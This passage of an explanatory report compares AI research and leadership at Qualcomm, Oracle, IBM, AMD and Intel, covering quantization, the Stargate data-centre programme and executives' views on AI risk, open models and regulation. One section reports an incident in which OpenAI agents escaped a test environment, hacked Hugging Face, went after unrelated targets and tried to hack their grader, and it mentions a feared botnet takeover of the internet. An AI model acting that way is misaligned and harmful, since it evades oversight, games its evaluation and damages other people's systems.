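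Hou's background suits Qualcomm's business. A phone has a small battery, no fan and memory shared with other apps, so a model that needs a data centre is of little use there. Much of the research under Hou has therefore aimed to make existing models smaller and faster. He was still speaking for the company on AI research in April 2025, when Qualcomm bought MovianAI, a Vietnamese generative AI laboratory that had been part of VinAI.

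### Quantization, or storing a model in fewer bits

Qualcomm's most influential AI research is probably on quantization, which means storing a model's parameters in fewer bits. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or 2 bytes. A model with 7 billion parameters then takes up 14 GB, more than many phones have available. At 4 bits each, the same parameters take up 3.5 GB.

Quantization also makes a model faster. A typical language model has to read nearly all its parameters from memory to write each token, and on a phone this usually takes longer than the arithmetic. The last column of the table shows the most tokens per second a phone could write if its memory supplied 70 GB a second, though real speeds are lower.

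| Bits per parameter | Different values available | Size of a 7-billion-parameter model | Maximum tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 14 GB | 5 |
| 8 | 256 | 7 GB | 10 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.5 GB | 20 |

The model loses accuracy because the software has to round every parameter to one of the available values. Suppose the numbers in one part of the model lie between −1 and 1. Sixteen evenly spaced values are then about 0.13 apart, which is often close enough. But if one number is 60, the values have to cover −60 to 60 and are 8 apart, so most of the small numbers become indistinguishable.

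Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues (2019), including Welling, addressed an early form of this problem in *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction*. They tested MobileNetV2, an image-recognition network designed for phones, which classified 71.7% of ImageNet test pictures correctly. Simple rounding to 8 bits reduced that to 0.1%, no better than guessing among the 1,000 categories. The researchers multiplied the small numbers in one layer and divided the matching numbers in the next layer by the same amount, which made the numbers more even in size without changing the network's answers. After a further correction for rounding errors, the 8-bit network scored 71.2%. The method needed no training data, so a phone maker could apply it to a model someone else had built.

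Language models are harder to reduce to 4 bits. Their parameters can be fairly even in size, but the intermediate results they calculate while reading a prompt include a few very large numbers. In *FPTQuant* (2025), Van Breugel, Bondarenko and colleagues at Qualcomm AI Research added four kinds of adjustment that make these results more even without changing what the original model calculates. Engineers can merge three of them into the model's parameters beforehand, so those three add no computation when the model runs. The researchers then trained the adjustments so that the 4-bit model's output matched the original's as closely as possible.

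The resulting models ran up to 3.9 times faster than the unquantized versions. They were at least as accurate as those from most earlier methods, though one method that was up to 29% slower was slightly more accurate. On a phone, the extra speed is probably worth the small loss in accuracy. Average scores can still hide losses on difficult tasks, so a developer would need to test the uses that matter.

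Qualcomm has used this research in demonstrations and products. In February 2023 it ran Stable Diffusion, an image generator with more than a billion parameters, on an Android phone without an internet connection. The phone produced a picture in under 15 seconds. Qualcomm's engineers had reduced the model's numerical precision from 32 bits to 8 with the company's open-source AI Model Efficiency Toolkit.

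### Oracle's two groups of researchers

Oracle bought Sun Microsystems in 2010 and renamed Sun's research laboratory Oracle Labs. The lab's machine learning group is small compared with the AI teams at IBM or Qualcomm, and much of its work concerns the reliability of ordinary business software. In 2020 it released Tribuo, a machine learning library for Java. Each Tribuo model contains a record of the data and settings that produced it, so a company can later see how it built the model and reproduce it.

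The group has also worked on fairness. In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick, Panda and Tristan questioned the common belief that making a model fairer makes it less accurate. In their experiments, they controlled how much bias was in the data. If past decisions were biased, a fair model appeared inaccurate because the test counted those decisions as correct. The conflict between fairness and accuracy disappeared when they tested against unbiased answers, which a bank or employer seldom has in practice.

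Sujith Ravi leads one team of Greg Pavlik's applied scientists in the cloud business. He previously worked on AI at Google and Amazon and founded SliceX AI, a start-up that made compact language models. At Google he helped develop models small enough to run on phones, a problem similar to Hou's at Qualcomm. Oracle's applied scientists adapt models to business tasks, such as answering questions from a company's own documents or turning English questions into database queries.

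Most of the language models Oracle offers come from other developers. Its cloud service has carried models from Cohere, Meta, xAI and Google, and Oracle has invested in Cohere. Oracle can therefore offer several capable models without paying to train one, but Pavlik and Ravi have little control over how those models behave when Oracle receives them.

### The executives who decide Oracle's AI strategy

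Larry Ellison co-founded Oracle in 1977 and was its chief executive until 2014. He remains the dominant figure in its strategy as executive chairman and chief technology officer. Safra Catz and Mark Hurd succeeded him as joint chief executives. Catz held the post alone after Hurd's death in 2019, and Oracle's move into large AI data centres began under her.

In September 2025 Catz became executive vice chair of the board, and Clay Magouyrk and Mike Sicilia jointly replaced her as chief executive. Neither made his career as an AI researcher. Magouyrk had joined from Amazon's cloud business in 2014 and helped build Oracle's cloud from the start. Sicilia had run the division that sells software to particular industries, such as hospitals and banks. Magouyrk matters more to AI developers because his experience is in the data centres they rent.

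### Oracle's part in Stargate

Stargate is a programme to build data centres for OpenAI. Ellison announced it at the White House in January 2025 with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, a Japanese investment company. The partners said they intended to spend $500 billion over four years. At the first site, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe constructs the buildings, and Oracle installs the computing equipment and rents the capacity to OpenAI.

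In July 2025 Oracle agreed with OpenAI to develop up to 4.5 gigawatts of additional Stargate capacity, roughly the output of four or five large nuclear reactors. OpenAI valued the agreement at more than $300 billion over five years, an average of more than $60 billion a year. Oracle's revenue in the year to May 2025 was $57.4 billion. By October 2025 OpenAI counted more than 8 gigawatts of planned Stargate capacity, including sites built with other partners.

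These are plans and contracts, and Oracle receives most of the money only as it delivers the capacity. At the end of February 2026, its customers had committed to $553 billion of future purchases, up from $130 billion a year earlier. Oracle has to pay for much of the equipment first, and in February 2026 it said it expected to raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year by borrowing and selling shares. If OpenAI needed less capacity than it had ordered, or could not pay for it, Oracle would still have its debts and leases.

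Stargate gives Oracle's leaders influence because training a frontier model requires a lot of computing capacity in one place, and few companies can supply it. A delay at an Oracle site could delay OpenAI's work. Ellison, Magouyrk and Sicilia help determine how much capacity OpenAI has and when, though they do not decide what it trains or when it releases a model.

They also influence the chipmakers, because Oracle chooses whose accelerators to install in much of its cloud. In October 2025 it announced that it would deploy 50,000 of AMD's MI450-series GPUs, starting in the second half of 2026. An order of that size gives AMD a chance to show that its chips and software work in a very large system, which Boppana's group had been trying to prove since Peng's time.

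## What have these leaders said about AI risk, open models and regulation?

Chief executives and policy officers make most of the five companies' public statements on these subjects. The main exceptions are Darío Gil, who argued for open models while director of IBM Research, and Fei-Fei Li, who took part in debates about AI law before joining AMD.

### The September 2026 call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and that progress had become much faster since the summer. He feared that progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.

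Amodei's other reason was an incident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of the model-sharing website Hugging Face. He wrote that the AI agents had acted as a group, attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. They did little damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

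Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Frontier developers give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that the evaluators can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. They would need government help, partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.
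3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

He did not propose to stop training models. Even the third step has easier and harder versions, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Amodei thought countries could most easily agree to ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still.

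Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day that developers needed to "pace the frontier" and also promised to admit outside evaluators, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two men's firmest commitment was therefore to inspection, which does not in itself slow development. In May 2023 both had signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

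The call matters to the five companies because some of them supply the developers who would slow down. Oracle rents data centres to OpenAI. AMD already had a 6-gigawatt agreement with OpenAI when it agreed in July 2026 to supply Anthropic with up to 2 gigawatts of GPUs from 2027 and to invest up to $5 billion in it, according to *AMD CEO苏姿丰：AI生态紧密合作利好长期效率* (2026) on the Chinese finance site 中财网.

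### Francesca Rossi's reply

Francesca Rossi is IBM's global leader for responsible AI and AI governance. She is a computer scientist at IBM's main research laboratory but does not direct its AI research, and her current job is closer to a policy officer's.

In an interview with the Italian magazine Formiche on 7 October 2026, Rossi said that safety and competitiveness are not opposing forces (Covato, 2026, *Chi saprà costruire fiducia vincerà la sfida dell'IA*). When Covato asked which existing risks people underestimate, Rossi named discrimination in hiring, credit and health care, and the loss of confidence that anyone can establish what is true. She thought the most neglected risk might be that people who rely too much on machines become worse at judging and learning for themselves. She also wanted more attention to retraining workers.

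Rossi did not dismiss the dangers that worry Amodei. She said no country wants AI systems that escape control or carry out large cyberattacks, and that this shared interest leaves room for the United States and China to agree on technical standards and testing methods. Such an agreement would be close to the easier versions of Amodei's third step.

She was blunter in November, at an event held by the Italian news agency Adnkronos. She said it is impossible to stop or slow a global process, in remarks that Zazoom's *Rossi Ibm* (2026) republished on 26 November. She added that the idea of slowing new capabilities treats them as if they were separate from the development of governance.

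Her doubt about feasibility is well founded, because Anthropic and OpenAI compete with each other and with Chinese developers, and President Trump opposed a slowdown. But an evaluator can start work inside one company without a global agreement. Her argument about governance is weaker. Amodei complains that capabilities are advancing faster than the means of controlling them, and developing the two together solves that problem only if a company is willing to slow its work on capabilities.

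### Lisa Su's reply

Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, responded to the same call to slow AI development in Taipei on 6 October. She told reporters that innovation and safety are not an either-or choice, and that the industry should cooperate on safety while continuing to innovate as fast as possible. Taiwan's Central News Agency reported her remarks in Newtalk's *科技領袖倡議放緩AI研發 蘇姿丰：創新與安全可並行* (2026).

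Accounts of how Su sees the risk differ slightly. *AMD's chief says demand is outrunning supply* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report, states that she does not believe AI will harm people. In Newtalk's account, she also said that the industry has to be aware of a new technology's possible negative effects. Together, the reports suggest that she is optimistic about AI but accepts that safety takes work.

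Stan objected that Su had offered cooperation instead of rules and had not named a regulator. Su did praise the Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force, but according to Stan it has no statutory authority, budget or place in government. The European Commission, by contrast, has been able since 2 August 2026 to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine their developers 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

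The objection is a good one because a company that delays a product to make it safer may lose customers to one that does not, and cooperation gives nobody the power to correct that. AMD also sells more chips when its customers build faster. However, Su was answering reporters' questions and did not argue against legislation.

A week earlier she had attended the White House meeting that produced a voluntary accord on AI safety. Under the accord of 29 September, frontier developers should have internal safety controls, a dedicated team to run them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the work (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). The signatories came from Nvidia, Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's companies. None came from the five companies compared here, which is unsurprising for an agreement about frontier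 models. Trump called the accord "morally" binding and stressed that the industry would police itself (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

### Larry Ellison on surveillance and incomes

Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman and chief technology officer, has talked more about what AI will do for society than about losing control of it. At a meeting with financial analysts in September 2024, he described a future in which AI watches video from police body cameras, street cameras and drones and reports problems as they happen. He said the police would behave better under constant supervision, and that citizens would too, because "we're constantly recording and reporting everything".

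Ellison presented this as a benefit. Critics usually object that people who know they are being watched also avoid lawful things, such as joining a protest, and that a government can turn such a system against its opponents. Oracle would have much to gain, since it sells databases and cloud services to governments. IBM had taken the opposite position in June 2020, when its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition software. He said IBM opposed using such technology for mass surveillance and racial profiling.

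At Oracle's AI World conference in October 2026, Ellison said AI would make the world "healthier and wealthier" and could pay for a universal high income, though governments would have to change (Hale, 2026, *Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison thinks AI could make us all rich*). A universal high income is a payment to everyone that provides well above a basic living. The main difficulty is political, because the profits from AI go first to the companies that own it and their shareholders, including Ellison, and a government would have to tax or otherwise redistribute them.

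### The AI Alliance

IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance on 5 December 2023 with more than 50 founding members, including universities, start-ups and public research bodies. Intel, AMD and Oracle were founding members, but Qualcomm was not. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which then sold access to the leading closed models, were not founding members either.

The alliance has mostly produced tools and shared resources. Its Open Trusted Data Initiative catalogues data sets with clear origins and licences, so that developers know what they can legally use to train models. Members also built SemiKong, a version of Meta's Llama model adapted to semiconductor manufacturing. These projects are useful, but none is on the scale of a frontier model.

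The alliance mainly asks governments not to restrict the release of open models. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to test for catastrophic dangers and keep the ability to shut the models down. Opponents said the bill would discourage developers from publishing weights, since nobody can control what strangers do with a downloaded model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Member companies such as Intel, AMD and Oracle did not necessarily agree with everything the alliance told lawmakers.

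### The case for openness and the misuse objection

Of the research heads, Gil argued most publicly for openness. When the alliance began, he told the Associated Press that the future of AI would depend on the open exchange of scientific ideas and on open technologies. Much of modern AI did develop through published papers and shared code. Supporters of openness also argue that more people can find a model's faults if they can examine it.

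Su made a similar case on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. She said open source gives people "a level of transparency and control" (*AMD’s Lisa Su defends open-source AI following Hugging Face security breach*, 2026). The incident helped her case, because Hugging Face had used a Chinese company's open model to contain the attack.

The objection to open models is that a developer cannot recall one after releasing it. A company that sells access to a closed model can look for suspicious requests, block a user or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of these things, and other people can retrain the model to remove its refusals. Outside evaluators of the kind Amodei proposed could inspect an open model before release but could not control it afterwards.

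This objection has little force against most of what IBM releases, because someone planning a cyberattack gains little from a small Granite model when stronger ones are available. It is much more serious for a model that can break into a company's systems by itself. Gil's argument does not overcome it in that case, though a ban on open models would have drawbacks too. Berkowitz reported that Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist, accused Amodei of making a case to "stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic. Amodei's three steps do not include such a ban, but strict limits on frontier models could still favour the companies already building them.

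### Krishna's forecast and the companies' interests

Krishna expects open-weight models to process 80% of all tokens within three to five years, probably nearer three, and large proprietary models to handle the other 20%. He made the forecast in an interview with the Indian broadcaster NDTV, which EconoTimes reported on 18 November 2026 in *IBM CEO Says Open-Weight Models Could Handle 80% of All Tokens* (2026). He also said that American companies led in frontier science, while China was about six months ahead in open-weight models.

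The forecast is about use, not revenue, and the two could differ greatly. If a proprietary model cost ten times as much per token, open models could process 80% of the tokens and earn less than a third of the revenue. The forecast is plausible for routine work such as sorting documents, where a cheap model is good enough. It also suits IBM, which sells software and advice to companies that run open models themselves.

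All five companies have a commercial reason to like open models, though most also earn money from closed ones.

| Company | What it gains from open models | Its business with closed models |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Customers for watsonx and for consulting | Builds OpenAI's models into its consulting platform |
| Intel | Demand for processors that run models on PCs and companies' own servers | Supplies processors for Microsoft's cloud |
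| AMD | Developers who can adapt models to its GPUs | Supplies OpenAI and, from 2027, Anthropic |
| Qualcomm | Models that engineers can shrink to fit a phone | Promotes sharing work between phones and the cloud |
| Oracle | Models it can offer without training its own | Rents data centres to OpenAI |

Qualcomm probably depends most directly on access to model weights, because its engineers need them to quantize a model. Oracle has the most mixed interests, since OpenAI is such a large part of its future business.

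### Precision regulation

IBM supports what it calls precision regulation, which means regulating particular uses of AI according to their risk rather than the technology itself. Under this approach, a company would face strict rules for using a language model to screen job applicants but few for using the same model to suggest films.

Christina Montgomery, then IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, explained the idea to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. She spoke as a policy officer. She asked Congress to do four things:

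- apply the strictest rules to the uses with the greatest risk to people and society;
- define clearly which uses count as high-risk;
- require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system;
- require companies to assess the effects of high-risk systems, including tests for bias.

Altman, who testified at the same hearing, wanted a new agency to license the most powerful models, while Montgomery preferred to rely on existing regulators. Her approach works well for harms from businesses' use of AI, such as unfair hiring, because a regulator can set rules for each setting and small developers avoid needless paperwork.

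The weakness of IBM's approach is that a model can be dangerous before anyone puts it to a regulated use. The July incident began during a test at OpenAI, so rules about hiring or lending would not have applied. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law aimed at frontier developers themselves. The law would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit recursive self-improvement and the overall pace at the frontier. IBM's approach would need at least some rules of that kind to deal with the risks Amodei describes.

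Montgomery also told the senators that companies should have their own ethics boards. She and Rossi co-chaired IBM's AI Ethics Board, which has members from research, law, policy and the business divisions. Employees in each division watch for risky projects and refer the difficult ones to the board. This lets IBM catch problems before it signs a contract. But the board is part of IBM, and outsiders can't easily tell how often it turns down profitable work.

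### IBM and the European rules

The EU's AI Act resembles precision regulation in that most of its requirements depend on how risky a particular use is. Montgomery praised the Act for this in March 2024, when the European Parliament approved it. The Act also places duties on developers of general-purpose models, regardless of how customers use them, and in 2025 IBM signed the voluntary code of practice that helps developers meet those duties.

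Krishna was much less friendly to regulation on 16 November 2026, when he told the news agency IANS in New Delhi that Europe was the only place to "regulate so hard that innovation becomes hard". He praised India's government for restraint and said that over-regulation had left Europe with "no ecosystem at all", according to IANS's *India ready to play a bigger role on global AI stage* (2026).

That last remark is an exaggeration. France has Mistral, which develops its own large models, and Finland produced Silo AI, which AMD bought. Krishna did not name a provision he wanted to change, so it is hard to tell whether IBM's policy has changed since Montgomery's statement. He may object mainly to the duties on general-purpose models, which fit badly with precision regulation. As chief executive he can change the company's position, but an interview in a country where he hopes to win business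 is weaker evidence of that position than a formal submission to lawmakers.

### Other statements on law

Fei-Fei Li has the most detailed record on regulation of the five companies' current research heads, all of it from before she joined AMD. In August 2024 she opposed SB 1047, arguing that it would harm open-source developers and university researchers. After vetoing the bill, Newsom asked her and other experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended that frontier developers publish more about their safety practices, and it supported outside evaluation and whistleblower protections. She thus favoured more formal checks than Su mentioned in Taipei.

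AMD and Oracle have spoken against strict limits on chip exports, which affect their sales directly. In January 2025, Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive vice president who handled policy, called the Biden administration's plan to cap exports of AI chips to most countries one of the most destructive rules ever to hit the American technology industry. The Trump administration withdrew the plan that May. The same month, Su told a Senate committee that countries unable to buy American chips would turn to other suppliers. Anthropic, by contrast, wants the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China.

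Intel's best-known AI policy proposals date from 2019, when Naveen Rao, then head of its AI products, and the company's privacy chief called for a US national AI strategy with more public money for research and easier access to government data. The proposals predate the AI Act and the current debate in Congress, and they don't show what Lip-Bu Tan thinks now. Qualcomm's interest in running models on phones also doesn't show what its leaders think of the Act or that debate.
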